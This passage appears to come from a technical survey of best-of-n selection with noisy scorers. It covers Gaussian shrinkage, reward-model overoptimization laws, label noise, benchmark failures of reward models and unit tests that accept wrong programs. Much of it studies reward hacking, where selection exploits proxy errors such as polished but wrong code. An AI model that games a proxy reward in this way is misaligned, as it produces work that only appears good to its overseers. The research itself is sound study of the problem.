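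If the selector also knows how quality is distributed, the best rule is to choose the answer with the highest expected quality given its score. With Gaussian quality and Gaussian errors, the selector finds this expected quality by shrinking each score towards μ, multiplying its distance from μ by the score's own reliability, s²/(s² + σ_i²), instead of by a common factor.

Suppose a scorer's error has σ = 2s and is drawn afresh each time it scores an answer. The selector scores 8 of 16 answers once and averages sixteen scores for each of the other 8. The averaged scores have σ = s/2 and a reliability of 0.8, while the single scores have a reliability of 0.2. If the best averaged score is 1.5s above the mean and the best single score is 3s above it, the selector picks the answer scored once. Shrinking each score toward the mean according to its reliability leaves the averaged score 1.2s above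 the mean and the single score 0.6s above it, so the selector picks the answer with the averaged score instead. With shrinking, a single score must be more than four times as far above the mean as an averaged score to be selected.

The expected gains over the whole pool are as follows.

| Rule | Gain, in units of s |
|---|---|
| Highest raw score among all 16 | 0.84 |
| Highest raw score among the 8 averaged ones | 1.27 |
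| Highest shrunken score among all 16 | 1.31 |

When the selector uses raw scores, an answer scored once wins 86% of the time, and the result is worse than if the selector had discarded half the pool. Shrinking the scores does slightly better than discarding, because an answer scored once is occasionally good enough to win despite its low reliability. With the average error variance, the formula for equal noise would predict a gain of 1.00s, which is too high for raw scores and too low for shrunken ones.

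Even when every score is equally noisy, the highest-scoring answer can be the wrong choice if the errors aren't Gaussian. In an example from Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, quality is either −1 or 1 and the error is either −10 or 10, so an answer that scores 9 (−1 + 10) is always worse than one that scores −9 (1 − 10).

The selector can't shrink each of scorer W's scores by its own reliability, because the noise level depends on the answer's quality, which is unknown. But if the two score distributions are known, the selector can still use the expected quality at each score. For scorer W, the best rule is to return the answer whose score is closest to 1.8. As n grows, this rule's success rate never falls and approaches 69%, while the success rate of taking the top score peaks at 65% and then declines towards zero.

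## Experiments in which the scorer's noise was set deliberately

The formulas so far assume a known distribution of errors, but a real scorer's distribution isn't known in advance. To test the formulas, researchers need a scorer whose noise they can increase deliberately and a measure of true quality that is practical to apply to thousands of answers. They have varied the noise by training the scorer with less data or fewer parameters, by corrupting some of its training labels, and by scoring each answer on fewer tests.

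### Proxies trained to imitate a gold model

To avoid the expense of measuring true quality, Gao and colleagues treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model from an earlier project as the truth. This gold reward model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always preferring the one it scored higher. The researchers trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of those labels and kept the rest for validation. A language model with 1.2 billion parameters then generated answers to prompts, best-of-n selected the answer with the highest proxy score for each prompt, and the gold model scored the selected answers.

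They plotted the gain in gold score against d, the square root of the KL divergence given by the standard formula. The curves rose and then fell, and a law with two coefficients fitted them:

gain = d(α − βd).

Here β is a fitted number, unrelated to the strength of a tilt. The researchers chose this form for the law after seeing results up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then ran best-of-n up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, and report that the law predicted the new results accurately, which is better evidence for it than a good fit to the earlier results.

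Under the law, the gain peaks at α²/(4β) when d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that d, which is four times the KL divergence. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gain peaks at 4 nats, or n of about 150, and returns to zero at 16 nats, or n of about 24 million. Halving β doubles the peak gain and moves the peak to 16 nats. So with a proxy whose β is somewhat smaller, the gain may not fall at any n that people use.

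Larger proxies had a smaller β. Both coefficients changed roughly logarithmically with the number of parameters, so the peak gold score could be predicted from the proxy's size. These trends exclude two proxies with fewer than 3 million parameters, whose accuracy was near chance.

More training data also raised gold scores and reduced overoptimization, but α and β changed less regularly with data than with proxy size. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance, which gives a validation loss of log 2, or 0.693. One pass over 2,000 comparisons brought the loss to 0.686, four passes over the same comparisons to 0.684, and one pass over 8,000 comparisons to 0.655. The extra passes didn't change the gold score after selection.

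Gao and colleagues varied the proxy's size and training data, which sets σ only indirectly. They measured validation loss, not the correlation between proxy and gold scores across responses to the same prompt. They found weak evidence that proxies with equal validation loss perform equally well under selection, regardless of their combination of size and data.

### The Gaussian model explains the rise but not the fall

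For n between 2 and 60,000, e_n is between 1.28 and 1.36 times d. If quality and error were normal and independent, the gain ρe_n s would therefore be nearly linear in d, with a slope of about 1.3ρs, and β would be close to zero. The proxy score would also be nearly linear in d, but its slope would be 1/ρ² times as large.

Gao and colleagues interpret α similarly, attributing the gap between it and the slope of the proxy score to regressional Goodhart, since part of the winner's lead is only error. The βd² term has no counterpart in the Gaussian model. They expect most of it to come from extremal Goodhart, which occurs when selection reaches answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, a proxy trained on data in which longer answers are better may keep rewarding length after it stops helping. They don't test this explanation separately.

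If the law held for every n, the gold score would eventually fall below the base model's average, and only scorer errors related to quality can cause that drop.

Gao and colleagues also found that the proxy scores were slightly concave in d and that a straight line fitted them badly. Normally distributed scores would give a slightly convex curve, and heavy-tailed errors would make it much more convex. The concavity suggests that the upper tail of the scores was thinner than a normal distribution's, so heavy-tailed errors are an unlikely cause of the fall.

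### A gold model is not human judgement

One prompt in the paper is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A proxy with 12 million parameters selected the following answers.

| n | Selected answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A ramble about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 3 | A pipe that has trouble staying full | 0.03 | −0.02 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
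| 30 | Something for stirring or moving liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 and 10,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

Best-of-n selects the right answer, a sponge, at n = 10, but by n = 30 it has switched to a worse one. The gold model's scores are also wrong here, since they put the pothole above the sponge. The answer at n = 30,000 has the highest gold score in the table, but most people who know the riddle would not consider it the best.

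The experiment can't detect errors of this kind, because it treats whatever the gold model prefers as better. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work. They also warn that reward models may be strongly correlated with each other, which would make a proxy look more accurate when judged by a gold model than when judged by people.

The choice of gold model can greatly affect how noisy a proxy appears. *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment* (Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues, 2025) used a public reward model called Eurus as the gold model. On one set of instructions, the rank correlations of three other public reward models with Eurus averaged only 0.32 to 0.40. If the paper had used one of those three as the gold model, Eurus would have looked like a noisy proxy.

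### How much gain a set of comparisons can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean law for the amount of training data. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias derive one from a simple model. There is a large collection of possible responses, each with an independent, normally distributed gold reward. A prompt makes each response a suitable answer with probability p. The training data consist of M pairwise comparisons, collected without knowing the rewards or the prompt. A selector uses the data to choose a suitable response, and K is the KL divergence between its choices and those of a base model that ignores reward. Whatever the selector does,

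gain ≤ s√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The paper writes σ where this formula has s, but it means the spread of gold reward and not the scorer's error.

The bound combines two separate limits. The limit from K uses a standard inequality: the mean of any quantity X under one distribution is at most the KL divergence from a second distribution plus the log of the mean of e^X under the second. Let X be t(f − μ), where f is the selected response's gold reward and t is any positive number. The base model chooses without regard to reward, so under it f is normal and the log of the mean of e^X is t²s²/2. The inequality then gives t × gain ≤ K + t²s²/2, or

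gain ≤ K/t + ts²/2.

The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/s, where it equals s√(2K).

M limits the selector's gain because M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses. The data contain no information about any others, so their expected reward stays at μ. The selector can therefore gain only by choosing a response that appears in the data and suits the prompt, and on average there are at most 2pM of those.

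Suppose the selector even knew their exact rewards. Its gain would be at most the mean of Z, the largest of their leads over μ, or zero if none is positive. Since e^(tZ) is at most 1 plus the sum of the exponentials for the individual responses, its mean is at most 1 + 2pM·e^(t²s²/2), which is no more than (1 + 2pM)e^(t²s²/2). Taking logs and dividing by t gives

gain ≤ log(1 + 2pM)/t + ts²/2,

and the best t gives s√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

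More data raises this limit very slowly. If p is 0.01, the limit from the data is 2.3s at M = 600 and 4.2s at M = 300,000, so using 500 times as many comparisons less than doubles it.

The bound is also fairly tight. A designer could pick about √(2M) responses and compare every pair, which uses all M comparisons and gives the full ranking of those responses. When K and the number of ranked responses that suit a prompt are both large, selecting by that ranking gives a gain of nearly s√(2 min{K, log(p√(2M))}). Because log √M is half of log M, this gain is below the upper bound by a factor of at most about √2.

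The model predicts that the gain levels off once K exceeds about log(pM), but it does not predict the fall that Gao and colleagues measured. In the paper's constructions, the proxy score is the expected gold reward given the data, and selecting harder on such a score never lowers expected quality. The fall therefore needs a further cause, such as a proxy that scores unfamiliar answers inaccurately.

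The model also leaves out generalisation. Its rewards are independent, so learning about one response gives no information about any other, whereas real reward models are useful because they can score answers that were not in their training data. The paper treats p as a rough stand-in for how well preference data generalises between prompts. Nobody has measured p, so the theory predicts the shape of the growth with M but not its level.

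### Testing the dependence on data

The experiment in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* has the same structure as the 2022 one but uses newer and larger models. The gold model has 70 billion parameters, and the proxies have 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion. A separate 4-billion-parameter model wrote 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and the researchers paired these responses to get 300 comparisons per prompt. They trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons.

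To test each proxy, they generated 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and computed the average gold reward of the best of n for values of n up to 8,192. The highest point of this curve is the peak gain for each M. They fitted the peak gains with a + b·g(M) for four choices of the function g. The table shows R², the share of the variation in peak gain that each fit explains, for best-of-n selection.

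| Proxy and labels | √log M | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, correct labels | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6B, noisy labels | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7B, noisy labels | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |

With correct labels, √log M reached 0.989 for the 1.7B proxy and 0.972 for the 4B proxy. Replacing best-of-n with an exponential tilt by proxy score gave similar results.

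These fits rule out growth like √M or M, but they barely distinguish √log M from log M. The two functions are almost linearly related for M between 600 and 300,000. For ten values of M evenly spaced in √log M, as in the main experiment, a straight line in √log M explains 99.8% of the variation in log M. Statistical tests found no significant difference between the two for the smallest proxy, but favoured √log M for both larger proxies when the labels were correct. The data are compatible with √log M, but the theory is the better reason to prefer it.

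Growth was smooth from 600 comparisons upwards, which is hard to reconcile with the threshold near 2,000 that Gao and colleagues reported. They found that larger proxies didn't pass the threshold much earlier than smaller ones, though they note that this contradicts other findings at OpenAI and may be specific to their setup.

Several details make the test less direct. The researchers raised M by adding prompts, with M = 600 meaning 300 comparisons on each of two prompts, so the growth in gain may come as much from the variety of prompts as from the number of comparisons. They also found each peak on the same 128 prompts that they used to measure its height, which biases the peak gain slightly upwards (a winner's curse). Finally, gold rewards weren't normally distributed within a prompt. In the four prompts that the paper examines, the distributions were skewed in the opposite direction to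 a Gumbel distribution, with a longer tail of bad responses (skewness between −0.75 and −0.22).

### Wrong labels are not the same as noisy scores

In some of the runs, the researchers drew each label at random from the Bradley–Terry model instead of always marking the response with the higher gold reward as better, so 33.6% of the 300,000 labels were wrong. If gold rewards are roughly normal, that error rate corresponds to labellers who make Gumbel errors of scale b ≈ 1.5s. Best-of-n selection with a scorer that made fresh errors of that size each time could gain at most s²/b, or about 0.65s.

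A proxy trained on such labels can do much better, because training combines many labels. With M = 300,000, the design that compares every pair covers 774 responses, each with 773 comparisons. A response's share of wins averages over these comparisons and, by a rough calculation, measures its quality with an error of about 0.12s, even though a third of the labels are wrong. A scorer with Gaussian errors of that size would keep about 99% of the possible gain.

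*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* proves that the loss from label noise disappears as M grows, but with b = 1.5s, its bound on the loss is still more than 1,000s at M = 300,000. The bound drops below s only at something like 10^38 comparisons. The true loss is surely much smaller than the bound, so the theorem doesn't usefully indicate when label noise stops mattering.

In the experiment, each response appeared in only one comparison, so label noise could average out only across responses that shared features. Suppose numbered lists make answers slightly better. Each pair in which only one answer has a list then gives one vote, +1 or −1, on whether lists help. If a fraction q of the labels is flipped at random, the average vote is multiplied by 1 − 2q, while its sampling error stays about the same. Estimating the effect of lists equally well therefore takes 1/(1 − 2q)² times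 as many comparisons, or four times as many at q = 25%.

With 33.6% of labels wrong, the same formula gives a factor of about 9. But under the Bradley–Terry model, most wrong labels fall on pairs of nearly equal quality, where they do less damage, so the factor is only about 4. If this were the only effect, label noise would act like a smaller dataset. In the theory's bound with p = 1, using a quarter of the comparisons at M = 300,000 lowers the limit by about 5%.

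Any error that remains after training stays the same each time the proxy scores an answer. If the training sample happened to contain too many votes for lists, the proxy overrates every answer with a list. Label errors that were random and unrelated to the answers thus become scoring errors that depend on what the answers contain. Averaging also can't remove mistakes that labellers share, such as a habit of picking the longer answer when in doubt.

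The paper plots peak gains with and without label noise but doesn't give their values. It reports that the √log M trend persisted with label noise, though the fit was looser. R² measures only how closely the points follow the curve, so it doesn't show how much the wrong labels reduced the gain. The paper suggests that more comparisons are needed before the noise averages out, as one would expect if wrong labels have the same effect as a smaller dataset.

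Label noise and a shortage of training data can each make quality start falling at quite small n. Jinnai and colleagues cite 2023 experiments by Dubois and colleagues in which best-of-n got worse beyond n = 16 with 25% label noise, about the rate at which human annotators disagree. In Jinnai and colleagues' own experiments, quality fell beyond n = 32 when the proxy had little training data. Quality can fall even with perfect labels, as it did in the experiments of Gao and colleagues, where every label agreed with the gold model.

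### Programs scored on a few test cases

One clean way to set a scorer's noise is to base its scores on only part of an exact test. Li did this with short programs that try to pack items into as few bins as possible. A program's score on one packing problem is a lower bound on the number of bins needed divided by the number it used, and its true quality is its average score on 200 fixed problems. The noisy scorer uses only m of those problems, drawn at random.

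Claude Haiku 5.5, a language model from Anthropic, wrote new versions of a simple starting program whose quality was 0.9430. Li then estimated the average true quality of the winner chosen from 300 of these versions using m problems. He repeated this with a larger model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, with an instruction to rewrite the program, and with a second task, planning short tours between cities. Scores on the tour task are scaled so that a simple starting program scores 1.

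| Setting | m = 1 | m = 4 | m = 16 | m = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the error, compared with m = 1 | 100% | 50% | 24% | 10% |
| Packing, Haiku, improve or vary | 0.9491 | 0.9496 | 0.9512 | 0.9529 |
| Packing, Haiku, rewrite | 0.9519 | 0.9532 | 0.9545 | 0.9550 |
| Packing, Sonnet, improve or vary | 0.9487 | 0.9493 | 0.9511 | 0.9525 |
| Packing, Sonnet, rewrite | 0.9525 | 0.9535 | 0.9545 | 0.9552 |
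| Tours, Haiku, improve or vary | 1.0101 | 1.0221 | 1.0306 | 1.0427 |

The error shrinks slightly faster than 1/√m because the scorer draws from only 200 problems without repeats, and at m = 200 there would be no error left.

Less noise gave a better winner in every setting. In the first packing row, the gain over the starting program grew from 0.0061 at m = 1 to 0.0099 at m = 64, more than 60% higher with the same 300 candidates, but this took 19,200 test runs instead of 300. With the rewriting instruction, most of the improvement came by m = 16. By then the winners' quality was close to 0.9556, about the best that either model's programs reached when the model kept modifying them without any selection, so a more accurate scorer could improve the result only slightly.

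When the instruction asked for only a small edit, at least 599 of each model's 600 programs had exactly the same quality. Selecting among them with even a perfect scorer would have improved quality very little, because s was nearly zero.

Unlike a learned reward model, this scorer has errors whose cause and size are known, and scoring on more problems reduces them. But Li reports best-of-n only at n = 300, so the results show how the gain depends on σ but not whether it levels off as n grows. They also don't show how the programs would do on packing problems outside the fixed 200.

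Li ran these selections mainly to compare them with iterated search, in which a language model repeatedly modifies a program and each new version replaces the old one if it scores better on freshly drawn problems. His theory treats the noise as a temperature and predicts that the search settles at the average quality of an exponential tilt whose strength grows roughly as √m. Quality rose with m in six of seven settings, but Li counts this only as a sanity check because any account of selection under noise predicts it. The predicted quality levels were wrong. On the packing task, the search achieved 62 to 88% of the predicted gain when the model edited the existing program and 109 to 119% when it wrote a new one.

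## Learned reward models measured against checkable answers

The amount of noise in an ordinary reward model isn't known in advance, so its errors have to be measured. A program can check answers to maths problems, coding exercises and multiple-choice questions, which makes this measurement possible. True quality is then 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't, so no gold reward model is needed.

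### Computing the whole curve from one pool

Suppose a model has written K answers to a prompt, a reward model has scored them, and a checker has marked each one right or wrong. Sort the answers from the lowest score to the highest. If best-of-n draws n of them at random, the answer at rank j wins when the draw includes it and the other n − 1 answers all rank below it. The probability of this is

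C(j−1, n−1) / C(K, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Adding up these probabilities for the right answers gives the exact success rate for every n up to K, without simulating any draws.

Suppose four answers are, from lowest score to highest, wrong, right, right and wrong. The success rate is 50% for n = 1 and n = 2, 25% for n = 3 and 0% for n = 4, because larger draws are more likely to include the wrong answer with the highest score.

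Gui and colleagues calculate their curves this way, giving tied answers their average correctness. The result is exact for the pool, but another pool from the same model would give a different curve. The curve varies most between pools when n is close to K. At n = K, each prompt contributes only its top-scoring answer, so the success rate over 500 prompts has a standard error of up to 2.2 percentage points.

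### Thirteen reward models on five tasks

Their largest test on real reward models uses PPE, a public benchmark that Frick and colleagues released in 2024. For each of five tasks, PPE has about 500 prompts, with 32 answers to each prompt. Four language models wrote the answers. The tasks are competition maths (MATH), graduate-level science questions (GPQA), general knowledge (MMLU-Pro), short Python programs (MBPP+) and instructions with checkable requirements (IFEval). Thirteen reward models, all from 2024 or earlier, scored the answers, giving 65 combinations of reward model and task.

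For each combination, Gui and colleagues calculated the tail excess, which is the success rate among the four top-scoring answers minus the success rate among all 32. At n = 8, about 70% of the selected answers come from these four. The tail excess was negative in six combinations, all on MBPP+.

| Reward model, on MBPP+ | Pairs ranked correctly | Tail excess (points) | Best n | Fall from best n to n = 32 (points) |
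|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-7B | 54% | −1.4 | 2 | 5.9 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 51% | −2.8 | 2 | 4.3 |
| Starling-7B | 39% | −15.7 | 1 | 16.5 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 46% | −3.9 | 1 | 4.5 |
| InternLM2-7B | 45% | −11.4 | 1 | 17.1 |
| Nemotron-340B | 48% | −6.8 | 1 | 7.6 |

After correcting for testing many combinations, Gui and colleagues found clear evidence on held-out prompts that a smaller n would help Eurus, Starling, InternLM2-7B and Nemotron. The evidence for the other two was weaker. Nemotron did worse than random selection despite having 340 billion parameters.

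As the theory predicts for right-or-wrong answers, the four models that ranked fewer than half the pairs correctly got worse immediately, and the other two improved at n = 2 before declining.

The failures also depended on which model wrote the programs. Eurus had a tail excess of +13.0 points on programs by Llama-3-8B and −12.7 points on programs by Claude 3 Haiku. The other five reward models in the table also had a positive tail excess on some models' programs and a negative one on others'. A reward model therefore has no single noise level on a task, even with the same prompts.

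The wrong programs with top scores looked more polished than other wrong programs. They were about 13% longer, slightly more likely to contain a docstring, and 13 percentage points more likely to have explanatory text around the code. But they were 13 points less likely to include examples or assertions. These correlations don't establish that the reward models scored the programs highly because of these features.

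### Taking the question away

In another test, Gui and colleagues had four reward models each score the same answers twice, once with the question and once without it. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open language model, wrote 256 answers to each of the 500 problems in MATH-500, a subset of MATH, and to each of 1,319 school-level problems from GSM8K.

No reward model showed a statistically clear fall in success rate on either set when it scored answers with the question included. Removing the question caused a clear fall for one model, Tulu-3 8B, on MATH-500. Its best n dropped from 64 to 4, and its success rate fell by 6 points between n = 4 and n = 256.

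Removing the question also changed the format of the input, because the answer now appeared as the user's message instead of the assistant's reply. This test alone therefore could not show whether a reward model needs the question to recognise a right answer. Gui and colleagues ran two controls that kept the normal format. One replaced the question with a note that it had been omitted, and the other paired each answer with the question from a different problem.

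| Input to Tulu-3 8B | Pairs ranked correctly | Excess in the top 1% (points) | Best n | Fall by n = 256, with 95% interval (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question and answer | 74% | +5.4 | 64 | 0.5 (−1.2 to 2.2) |
| Answer only, as the user's message | 58% | −3.1 | 4 | 6.0 (3.2 to 8.8) |
| Note in place of the question | 70% | +4.9 | 96 | 0.8 (−0.7 to 2.3) |
| Wrong question | 61% | +2.3 | 16 | 1.0 (−1.4 to 3.4) |

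Tulu performed almost as well with the note as with the question. The missing question therefore can't be the only cause of the fall, and the change of format probably contributed. Skywork's 4-billion-parameter reward model showed no clear fall in any of the same four conditions. Its success rate was highest at n = 256 even when it was given only the answer.

The high-scoring answers in Tulu's failing condition were shorter than the rest, had fewer equations, and were less likely to have the final answer in a box. In code, the wrong answers that scored near the top were longer than usual, so a correction for length would not fix both failures.

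### What the scores look like

When answers are either right or wrong, all the correct answers have the same true quality, and so do all the incorrect ones. Differences in score within either group are therefore errors by the reward model. Heavy-tailed errors would show up as occasional extreme scores.

In 2024, Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of all outputs together. Starling-7B's scores for 16,000 short texts written by Llama 7B-chat were roughly normal, as were a smaller reward model's scores for random strings of tokens. Starling's scores for random strings had a heavier tail than a normal distribution, but the tail may still have been light.

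They also used an optimisation method to search for texts with extreme scores. The highest-scoring text it found scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33. Llama was extremely unlikely to write this text. A model that returned it 1% of the time would diverge from Llama by about 13 nats and raise the average score by only 0.02. A reward with an exploitable heavy tail would allow much larger gains with much less divergence.

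The Starling reward model lost 16.5 points on MBPP+ because it ranked wrong programs above right ones. That can happen even when the scores are normal, so the other result for Starling didn't mean that it was safe for best-of-n.

In a newer test with larger pools, Yano and colleagues took 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairings of a problem with a language model, covering maths, formal proofs and programming. They scored the answers with six reward models that rank near the top of a public leaderboard. For one set, answers to MATH problems by the language model Pythia-12B, they fitted several distributions to the scores of right and wrong answers separately. The table gives the share of fits that passed an Anderson–Darling test, which checks whether a sample could plausibly have come from a given distribution.

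| Reward model and answers | Normal | Student-t | Skew-normal | Laplace | Gumbel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAMO 8B, right | 47% | 53% | 74% | 23% | 9% |
| Skywork Llama 8B, wrong | 45% | 48% | 67% | 3% | 1% |
| Skywork Qwen 1.7B, right | 45% | 44% | 65% | 23% | 15% |
| Skywork Qwen 1.7B, wrong | 23% | 27% | 43% | 0% | 8% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B, right | 41% | 42% | 56% | 22% | 14% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B, wrong | 9% | 9% | 41% | 2% | 16% |

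Student-t distributions fitted the scores hardly any better than normal ones. Allowing for skew improved the fit much more. Gumbel distributions are also skewed, but they usually fitted worse than normal ones, probably because their skew is fixed and much greater than that of these scores.

These fits mainly describe the bulk of the scores. The paper's reported likelihoods imply that a typical fit to wrong answers used about 300 scores. A sample of that size contains almost no information about the top 0.1%, which determines the result at n = 1,000.

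### Wrong answers have more variable scores

Yano and colleagues also compared the means and variances of the scores for right and wrong answers. Right answers had the higher mean score for all six reward models on all three sets of answers. Wrong answers had the larger variance in 16 of these 18 comparisons. Problem-by-problem comparisons gave similar results, with wrong answers more variable in about 80% of cases.

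Independent errors would give both groups the same variance, so these figures contradict the assumption of independence. If the scores were exactly Gaussian, success would rise and then fall towards zero in 71% of the cases, and it would fall from the start in another 10%.

The measured averages don't show such a collapse up to n = 8,192. The table gives the success rate over all 2,878 combinations for the four reward models with published figures.

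| Reward model | n = 32 | n = 256 | n = 2,048 | n = 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork Qwen 1.7B | 32.6% | 35.1% | 36.6% | 37.3% |
| Skywork Qwen 4B | 33.1% | 35.4% | 37.1% | 37.5% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 33.5% | 36.4% | 38.7% | 39.5% |
| Allen AI Llama 8B | 31.5% | 33.0% | 34.0% | 34.3% |

One possible reason is that the predicted falls come later. The average means and variances on GSM8K give a turning scale of about 125 for Skywork Qwen 8B but about 10^17 for Skywork Llama 8B.

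Another reason is the shape of the distributions. On GSM8K, the scores of wrong answers have a longer tail on the low side for all six reward models. Very low scores raise the variance without making wrong answers more likely to be selected, so a Gaussian fitted to the mean and variance overestimates how often wrong answers get very high scores. For Pythia-12B's answers to MATH problems, however, the two variances are similar, and the scores of wrong answers have a longer tail on the high side for most of the reward models.

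Yano and colleagues report results separately for the problems on which reward hacking occurs. For Skywork Qwen 8B, success on these problems was 15.7% at n = 32 and 16.2% at n = 256, but only 4.9% at n = 8,192. Some of the fall probably comes from how the problems were selected. Most draws of 8,192 from a pool of 10,000 include the pool's top-scoring answer, so the result at that n depends largely on one answer per problem. Even if the true success rate were 50% at every n, about half of the pools would have a wrong answer at the top, and their curves would fall towards zero. Selecting the problems with falling curves would then show a large drop in success even though the true rate was constant.

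The paper compared its predicted curves with measured ones only in simulations. On real scores, it tested a stopping rule based on the theory. The evidence for unequal spreads is therefore much stronger than the evidence that the Gaussian formulas predict where success peaks.

### Unit tests that accept wrong programs

Programmers often check code with a small set of unit tests, which is a scorer with only two scores, pass and fail. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024), a model writes programs until one passes the tests in a standard benchmark. The paper treats the results of much more extensive tests as the truth, so a program that passes the standard tests but fails the extensive ones is a false positive.

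Stroebl and colleagues found that among programs that passed the tests, those from weaker models were more likely to be wrong. Resampling removes programs that fail the tests, but not wrong ones that pass. Some of the weaker models could therefore never match a single attempt by GPT-4o, however many programs they wrote.

They suggest that weaker models write fragile programs that exploit gaps in the tests. But weaker models also write more wrong programs, which would produce part of the effect even if each wrong program were no more likely to pass. Suppose the tests accept every correct program and 5% of wrong ones. If 20% of a model's programs are correct, 83% of those that pass are correct, compared with 99% if 80% of its programs are correct.

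The paper also shows that the best number of attempts is often below 10, even with no penalty for extra attempts. This result depends on counting a false positive as worse than returning nothing. If a right program is worth 1 and a false positive is worth −c, returning a program that passes is worthwhile only when its chance of being right is above c/(1 + c), which is 80% for c = 4. Later attempts matter only for tasks on which all earlier attempts failed, and these tend to be hard, so programs that pass are often wrong. Without the penalty for false positives, more attempts just raise the success rate toward a ceiling.

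In October 2026, *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* reported a replication on three sets of programming problems. It defined the false-positive rate differently, as the share of wrong programs that the tests accept, and found that this rate rises with the ability of the model that wrote the programs. This finding is compatible with the 2024 result, although the two sound like opposites. In the example above, even if the tests accepted 15% of the stronger model's wrong programs, three times the share for the weaker model, 96% of the stronger model's passing programs would still be right.

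The paper adds that, when the verifier gives scores, the rise comes from the acceptance threshold. A stronger model's wrong answers may score higher along with its right ones, so more wrong answers pass a fixed threshold. This effect doesn't apply to best-of-n on one model's answers, because it has no such threshold.

### Which measurements predict trouble

Gui and colleagues tested three ways of predicting when a limit on n would help. They split the prompts for each of the 65 combinations of reward model and task in half, chose a limit on one half, and tested it on the other. Swapping the halves gave 130 cases. The limit clearly helped in nine of them, eight in code and one in GPQA.

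The AUC in the table is the probability that a predictor gives a higher risk to a case in which the limit helped than to one in which it didn't. Average precision measures how well the predictor ranks the nine cases at the top of its list. Random guessing would score about 0.07 on average precision.

| Predictor | AUC | 95% interval | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tail excess | 0.983 | 0.954 to 0.998 | 0.825 |
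| Pairwise ranking accuracy | 0.972 | 0.927 to 0.995 | 0.747 |
| Spread of the top scores | 0.355 | 0.133 to 0.589 | 0.057 |

Tail excess and ranking accuracy both worked well, and nine positive cases are too few to tell which is better. The theory gives a reason to prefer tail excess, since a scorer can rank most pairs correctly and still fail on the highest-scoring candidates. On this benchmark, though, the reward models with bad tails also ranked pairs badly.

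When Tulu saw only the answers in the maths tests, its ranking accuracy did not predict how much its success rate would fall. It ranked 58% of pairs correctly on MATH-500 and 57% on GSM8K, but its success rate fell by 6 points on MATH-500 and by only 0.2 points on GSM8K, which is well within sampling error.

The spread of the top scores did no better than guessing. It can be computed without checked answers, but it doesn't show whether the answers with extreme scores are right. Tests of reward-model tails that use only scores have the same limitation.

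Ranking accuracy should be measured between answers to the same prompt. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, the verifier separated right from wrong solutions on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software-engineering tasks, with an AUC of 0.79 when all tasks were pooled but 0.75 within tasks. The pooled figure was higher because the verifier gave higher average scores on easier tasks.

Calibration, the agreement between a scorer's stated probabilities and the frequency of right answers, is a less direct guide to best-of-n accuracy. Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers*, report that a better-calibrated scorer improved best-of-64 accuracy on maths problems by up to 6% relative to other scorers. But a strictly increasing rescaling of the scores can change calibration and never changes which answer is selected. Their scorer also uses all the answers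 in the pool to score each one, so the gain more likely came from better ranking.

### Which noise model comes closest

Independent, light-tailed noise is a reasonable first approximation for many of these scorers. In 59 of the 65 combinations in PPE, the top-scoring answers were right at least as often as the rest of the pool. No reward model clearly got worse on the two maths sets when given the questions, and Yano and colleagues' fits provide no evidence that heavy tails are common.

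The failures contradict the approximation whatever the tail of the error distribution. Starling, InternLM2-7B and Nemotron did worse than random selection on code, which is impossible with independent errors. Eurus peaked at n = 2, but in the cases Gui and colleagues calculated, the peak was at about n = 5 even for Student-t errors with one degree of freedom. A more plausible explanation than heavy tails is that Eurus works well on some prompts and writers and badly on others.

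Scorers can also share errors. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* reports that a third of the wrong answers to MATH-500 problems were accepted by at least six of eight language models acting as judges. The error seems to come partly from the answers themselves, so adding more judges of the same kind would remove only part of it.

Of the simple models, the one with separate score distributions for right and wrong answers describes the data best. It allows for unequal spreads and skewed shapes, and it can produce every kind of curve in the measurements. This flexibility makes it worse at prediction, because it requires measuring the extreme upper tail of both distributions. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* estimated the distributions from small labelled samples and used an exact formula to predict success at larger n. For top-score selection, its predictions were no better than those from extending a fitted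 power law.

### Why a plateau is hard to confirm

With the question included, seven of the eight maths curves measured by Gui and colleagues peaked between n = 12 and n = 160, and the success rate at n = 256 was 0.1 to 0.7 points below the peak. These nearly flat curves look more like the Gumbel ceiling than Gaussian growth, although a Gaussian scorer can produce almost the same curves.

Suppose half the answers to each prompt are right and a scorer ranks 75% of pairs correctly on average. It could rank 75% correctly on every prompt, or 95% on half the prompts and 55% on the rest. The success rates below were calculated numerically.

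| Scorer | n = 32 | n = 64 | n = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel, equally accurate on all prompts | 74% | 75% | 75% |
| Gaussian, equally accurate on all prompts | 89% | 91% | 95% |
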